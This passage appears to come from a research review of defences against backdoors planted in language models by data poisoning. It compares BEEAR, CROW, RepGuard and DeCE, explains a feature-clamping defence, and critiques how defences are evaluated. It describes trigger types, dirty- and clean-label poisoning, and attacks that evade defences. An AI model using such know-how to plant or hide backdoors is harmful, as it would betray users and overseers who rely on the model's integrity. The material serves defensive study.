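Most results for these defences come from their developers, who tested them on different attacks and models. Zeng and colleagues ran four defences on the same backdoored language models and found that none worked well against both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning.

### Four defences on the same backdoors

Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B using three datasets: AG News (news stories to sort by topic), SST-2 (film reviews to judge as positive or negative) and LLM-LAT (safety-related requests). The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a sentence style. Each trigger type had a dirty-label and a clean-label version, for a total of 54 settings.

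The four defences were RepGuard, which splits hidden states with a mask; DeCE, which modifies the training loss; and BEEAR and CROW, which rely on a trigger disturbing the hidden states in a recognisable way.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed in *BEEAR* that triggers of many forms shift a model's hidden states in roughly the same direction. Their defence searches for a single vector that, when added to one layer, makes the model give unwanted answers to many prompts. It then trains the model to answer properly despite that vector. The defender has to supply examples of proper answers, such as refusals, and of unwanted ones, such as replies that begin with "Sure".

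Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, found that triggers make a backdoored model's hidden states change more abruptly from layer to layer. Their defence fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples with slightly perturbed inputs, and penalises the average of

1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₋₁),

where *h*ₗ is the hidden state at layer *l*.

The table gives attack success after each defence, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger. Without a defence, the averages were 98% for dirty-label and 95% for clean-label attacks.

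| Defence | Llama, dirty | Llama, clean | Gemma, dirty | Gemma, clean | Qwen, dirty | Qwen, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% | 14% | 88% | 11% | 86% |
| CROW | 16% | 91% | 13% | 89% | 10% | 86% |
| *RepGuard* | 92% | 31% | 90% | 27% | 87% | 22% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% | 56% | 61% | 52% | 58% |

The undefended figures are uncertain. Zeng and colleagues list the same figures for all three models here, but different ones in a later experiment. For the dirty-label rare-word attack on Llama with LLM-LAT, they give 82.4% in one place and 61.2% in the other. Small differences therefore mean little, but the reversal between *RepGuard* and the first two defences is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

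*RepGuard*'s failure against dirty-label attacks is hard to explain because *RepGuard* itself reports good results on backdoors that cause refusals or harmful compliance. Attackers normally plant such backdoors by changing the response to a triggered prompt, which amounts to dirty-label poisoning. *RepGuard* and the comparison share two authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

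### Trigger, weights and their interaction

To explain the reversal, Zeng and colleagues compare a clean and a poisoned model, each on clean and triggered inputs. In all four conditions they measure the margin *g*, which is the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the original label. In the subscripts below, the first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered). The total shift caused by the backdoor splits into three parts:

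*g*_PT − *g*_CC = (*g*_CT − *g*_CC) + (*g*_PC − *g*_CC) + *I*.

The first bracket is the trigger effect, which is how the trigger changes a clean model's response. The second is the weight effect, which is how poisoning changes the model's response to clean inputs. The interaction effect *I* is the extra shift when a poisoned model processes a triggered input.

In the dirty-label phrase attack on Gemma with AG News, the margin rose by 18.7. The interaction accounted for 18.2 of this, or 97%, while the trigger effect was 0.5 and the weight effect was close to zero. The interaction made up 87% of the total with the rare-word trigger and 89% with the style trigger.

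Any well-hidden backdoor should give a similar result. A clean model mostly ignores the trigger, and a poisoned model that stays accurate on ordinary inputs can't favour the wrong label much on those inputs. Nearly all of the shift towards the wrong label therefore has to come from the poisoned model and the trigger together, whether or not the attacker changed any labels. Finding a difference between the two kinds of poisoning requires looking at the features that produce the shift.

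### Four roles for features

Zeng and colleagues use SAEs to divide the residual stream into features. A feature's contribution to the margin is its activation multiplied by the inner product of two directions, its own and the one that favours the target label over the original. For each attack, they take about 60 features whose contributions change most between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered ones. They then assign each feature a role:

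- *Interaction*: more than twice as active under attack as in any other condition.
- *Suppressed*: active in the other conditions but almost silent under attack.
- *Weight-modified*: more than twice as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger.
- *Mixed*: everything else.

The rule also adds a small minimum activation to these comparisons, so that features that barely activate don't qualify by chance. The table gives the average activations of one example feature for each role, all from Gemma with AG News, and each role's share across all models and datasets.

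| Role | Example | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Share, dirty-label | Share, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | f117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47% | 21% |
| Suppressed | f22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25% | 21% |
| Mixed | f70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19% | 46% |
| Weight-modified | f837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8% | 12% |

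The most common feature role was interaction in all 27 dirty-label settings and mixed in all 27 clean-label settings. With the rare-word trigger on Gemma and AG News, for example, the dirty-label attack had 35 interaction features and 10 mixed ones, while the clean-label attack had 10 interaction features and 26 mixed ones.

This difference may come from how the two attacks train the model. A clean-label trigger appears on inputs that already belong to the target class, so the model can learn it by strengthening features it already has. A dirty-label trigger has to override evidence for the input's true class, so the model may need to learn a separate feature for it.

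The boundary between the roles is partly arbitrary, because "mixed" covers every feature that doesn't fit another definition. Feature f70759's activation nearly doubles under attack, so the feature would count as interaction if the rule required a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.

Dirty-label attacks had the larger share of interaction features at every combination of factor and minimum activation that Zeng and colleagues tried. On Gemma the gap was 31 percentage points with the main settings, but only 10 to 21 with the other 15 combinations. Some figures also do not fit the published rule. Raising the minimum activation makes it harder for a feature to count as interaction, so the share should fall or stay the same, but for dirty-label attacks on Llama it rose from 38% to 96% as the minimum went from 0 to 1. The results therefore support the direction of the difference between the two kinds of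 attack better than its size.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that BEEAR and CROW work when a backdoor has features of its own and fail when its signal is entangled with ordinary features. They call the problem structural and doubt that a defence built on one fixed assumption can cover both kinds of attack.

### Clamping features to a reference

Their own defence, feature clamping, is a test of this explanation. It resets suspicious features while the model runs:

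1. Run the suspect model on a small set of clean calibration inputs and on the inputs to be protected, and record the SAE activations.
2. Score each feature *i* by |μᵢ(protected) − μᵢ(clean)| / (σᵢ + ε), where μᵢ is its average activation, σᵢ its standard deviation on the clean inputs, and ε a small constant.
3. For the features with the highest scores, replace the activation *z*ᵢ with the value *z*ᵢʳᵉᶠ from a reference model.
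4. Pass the changed hidden state on to the later layers.

If *S* is the set of selected features and *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, the new hidden state is

*h*′ = *h* + Σ_{i∈S} (*z*ᵢʳᵉᶠ − *z*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ.

Everything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in *h*. This avoids a problem Antoun and colleagues found with the Gaperon triggers, where poor reconstruction alone could stop a backdoor.

Base Clamp takes its reference values from the public model that the attacker started from. On average, it reduced attack success to 4–6% for dirty-label attacks and 5–10% for clean-label attacks, depending on the model. CC Clamp takes its reference values from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and it reduced average attack success to 3–5% for both kinds.

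A backdoor can share features with the task, just as the Gaperon triggers share attention heads with ordinary French. It can evidently still be removed by changing how active those features are, since clamping works on both kinds of attack. For example, feature f70759 has an activation of 27.6 in the clean model and 52.9 under attack, and the increase of 25.3 adds 3.2 to the margin, or about 0.13 per unit. Resetting the feature to 27.6 removes that 3.2 and leaves its ordinary activation in place. Deleting the feature would also remove the 3.5 that it contributes on ordinary inputs, which is probably necessary for recognising stories of the target class.

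Entanglement also does not explain why *RepGuard* fails on dirty-label attacks, whose isolated features should be easier to separate. Another possible explanation is that the defences look for different traces. Clean-label triggers may not cause the constant shift that BEEAR searches for or the abrupt changes that CROW penalises. If so, premise 3 of the argument for separation would fail, not premise 4. Measuring both traces in the clean-label models would test this.

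The clamping experiment does not settle how important the four roles are. It selects features by how far their average activation shifts, not by how much they contribute to the margin, so the clamped features may differ from the 60 that received roles. A weight-modified feature such as f837 would probably not be selected, because clean and triggered inputs activate it almost equally in the poisoned model (9.5 and 9.8). Clamping only the mixed features, and then only the interaction features, would give clearer evidence.

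### What clamping requires

A defender needs an SAE for the model, clean calibration inputs and a reference model. CC Clamp's reference is a clean model that already does the task, so a defender who had one could usually use it instead of the suspect model. Base Clamp is more practical, but it assumes the public base model is clean, which is false if someone planted the backdoor during pretraining.

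The selection step also depends on how many of the protected inputs contain the trigger. If all of them do, the average activation of f70759 in the poisoned model rises by 24.2. If one in a hundred does, it rises by only 0.24, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

Base Clamp left between 15% and 28% attack success in seven of the 54 settings. Six of these involved LLM-LAT, including all three clean-label attacks on Gemma (22% to 28%). CC Clamp's worst result was 15.4%, for clean-label style triggers with LLM-LAT on both Gemma and Llama. Each figure is the lowest attack success that Zeng and colleagues found without much loss of clean accuracy. A defender who has no triggered inputs can't tune the defences this way, and might do worse.

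### Differences among dirty-label backdoors

BEEAR and CROW do not stop every dirty-label backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, planted by pairing triggered requests with harmful responses. With a style trigger, the attack success rate after BEEAR was still 58.6%. With a word trigger, BEEAR lowered the model's helpfulness score to 1.59 out of 10. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the attack success rate after BEEAR never exceeded 24% in a dirty-label setting.

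The shift that BEEAR looks for may well have been present. Iwahana and colleagues averaged the change in activations that each trigger causes and compared the directions of these averages. From the middle layers on, two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types often reached 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may be due to the triggers producing similar answers.

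BEEAR's success also varies with the model and the attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEEAR barely helped against backdoors that make small Llama models refuse harmless requests. The paper also found that EmbedX, an attack that constrains the shift its trigger causes, was much more resistant to BEEAR.

CROW was weak against refusal backdoors in two separate tests. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested it on six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B. The attack success rate after CROW was at most 2.5% for five of them, but 24.5% for the sixth, which causes refusals. In the original tests by Min and colleagues, the rate was still 19.6% for a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B. Increasing the weight of the penalty brought this below 3%, but a defender who can't measure attack success would not know that the penalty was too weak.

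The tests on Gemma-3-4B also show that conclusions about a defence can depend heavily on which backdoors are tested. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 0% and 22.5% on the two backdoors that change sentiment, but at 95% to 100% on the four that cause refusals or insert code. Someone who tested only the sentiment backdoors might have concluded that fine-tuning was nearly enough.

### How researchers test defences

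Such narrow testing is common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most used about three datasets and between one and five attacks. About 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST's handwritten digits, while only about a fifth used ImageNet. Few tested clean-label attacks. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy.

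Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences on image classifiers. On ImageNet, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the classifiers usable, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the methods that best suppressed the clean-label attack Narcissus reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Some defences also damaged models that had no backdoor. AIBD left them with an average accuracy of 3.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 80% after some other defences. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might give better results.

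They recommend testing on easy and hard datasets, several types of model, and both old and recent attacks, including adaptive ones. They also ask researchers to repeat each experiment, report running time, and measure how a defence affects a clean model. By these standards, the study by Zeng and colleagues covers an unusually wide range of attacks. But it does not test an attacker who knows about clamping, and it gives no results for clamping a model without a backdoor.

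### What clean accuracy hides

Even when a paper reports clean accuracy, the average can obscure large losses on individual classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), a repair method called D3 reduced attack success on a CIFAR-100 classifier to 0.05% and raised average clean accuracy by 0.72 percentage points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

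If *w*_c is the share of test images in class *c*, and *R*_c is the change in that class's accuracy, the change in average accuracy is

Δ*A* = Σ_c *w*_c*R*_c.

With 100 equally large classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, and an equal gain in another class cancels it. Song and colleagues therefore propose reporting the largest loss in any class and the average loss among the worst-affected fifth of classes.

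Chance alone would usually cause some loss in the worst class. Suppose repair turns each answer from right to wrong with a probability of 10%, and from wrong to right with the same probability. With 100 test images per class, the change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The largest loss among 100 classes would typically be about 11 points, well below a loss of 25 points.

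In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's target class was never the worst affected. In one of the other 12, a patch attack on CIFAR-100 repaired by pruning neurons, the target class lost 52 points of accuracy while average accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Pruning may have removed neurons that both the backdoor and the target class depended on. In a smaller test on clean-label attacks, the largest loss in any class ranged from 1.5 to 13.8 points, while average accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points.

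The same cancellation can occur within a class. If a model answers 920 of 1,000 ordinary inputs correctly both before and after repair, its clean accuracy stays at 92%, but as many as 80 answers may have changed from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right. Song and colleagues compare classes, so their measures would miss these changes too. Counting the inputs that the model answered correctly before repair but incorrectly afterwards would reveal them.

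For models that write text, even this count may not be enough, because an answer can change in many ways without becoming clearly wrong. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* reports separate scores for each capability benchmark, for coding and for safety, as well as the KL divergence between output distributions.

A low attack success rate has a similar weakness, because a model that writes nonsense also fails to give the attacker's answer. Accuracy on triggered inputs, which Khaddaj and colleagues measured for images, shows whether the model gives the right answer again. For opinions, the equivalent check is whether the model returns to its original position. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing a planted positive bias sometimes left a model more negative than the baseline.
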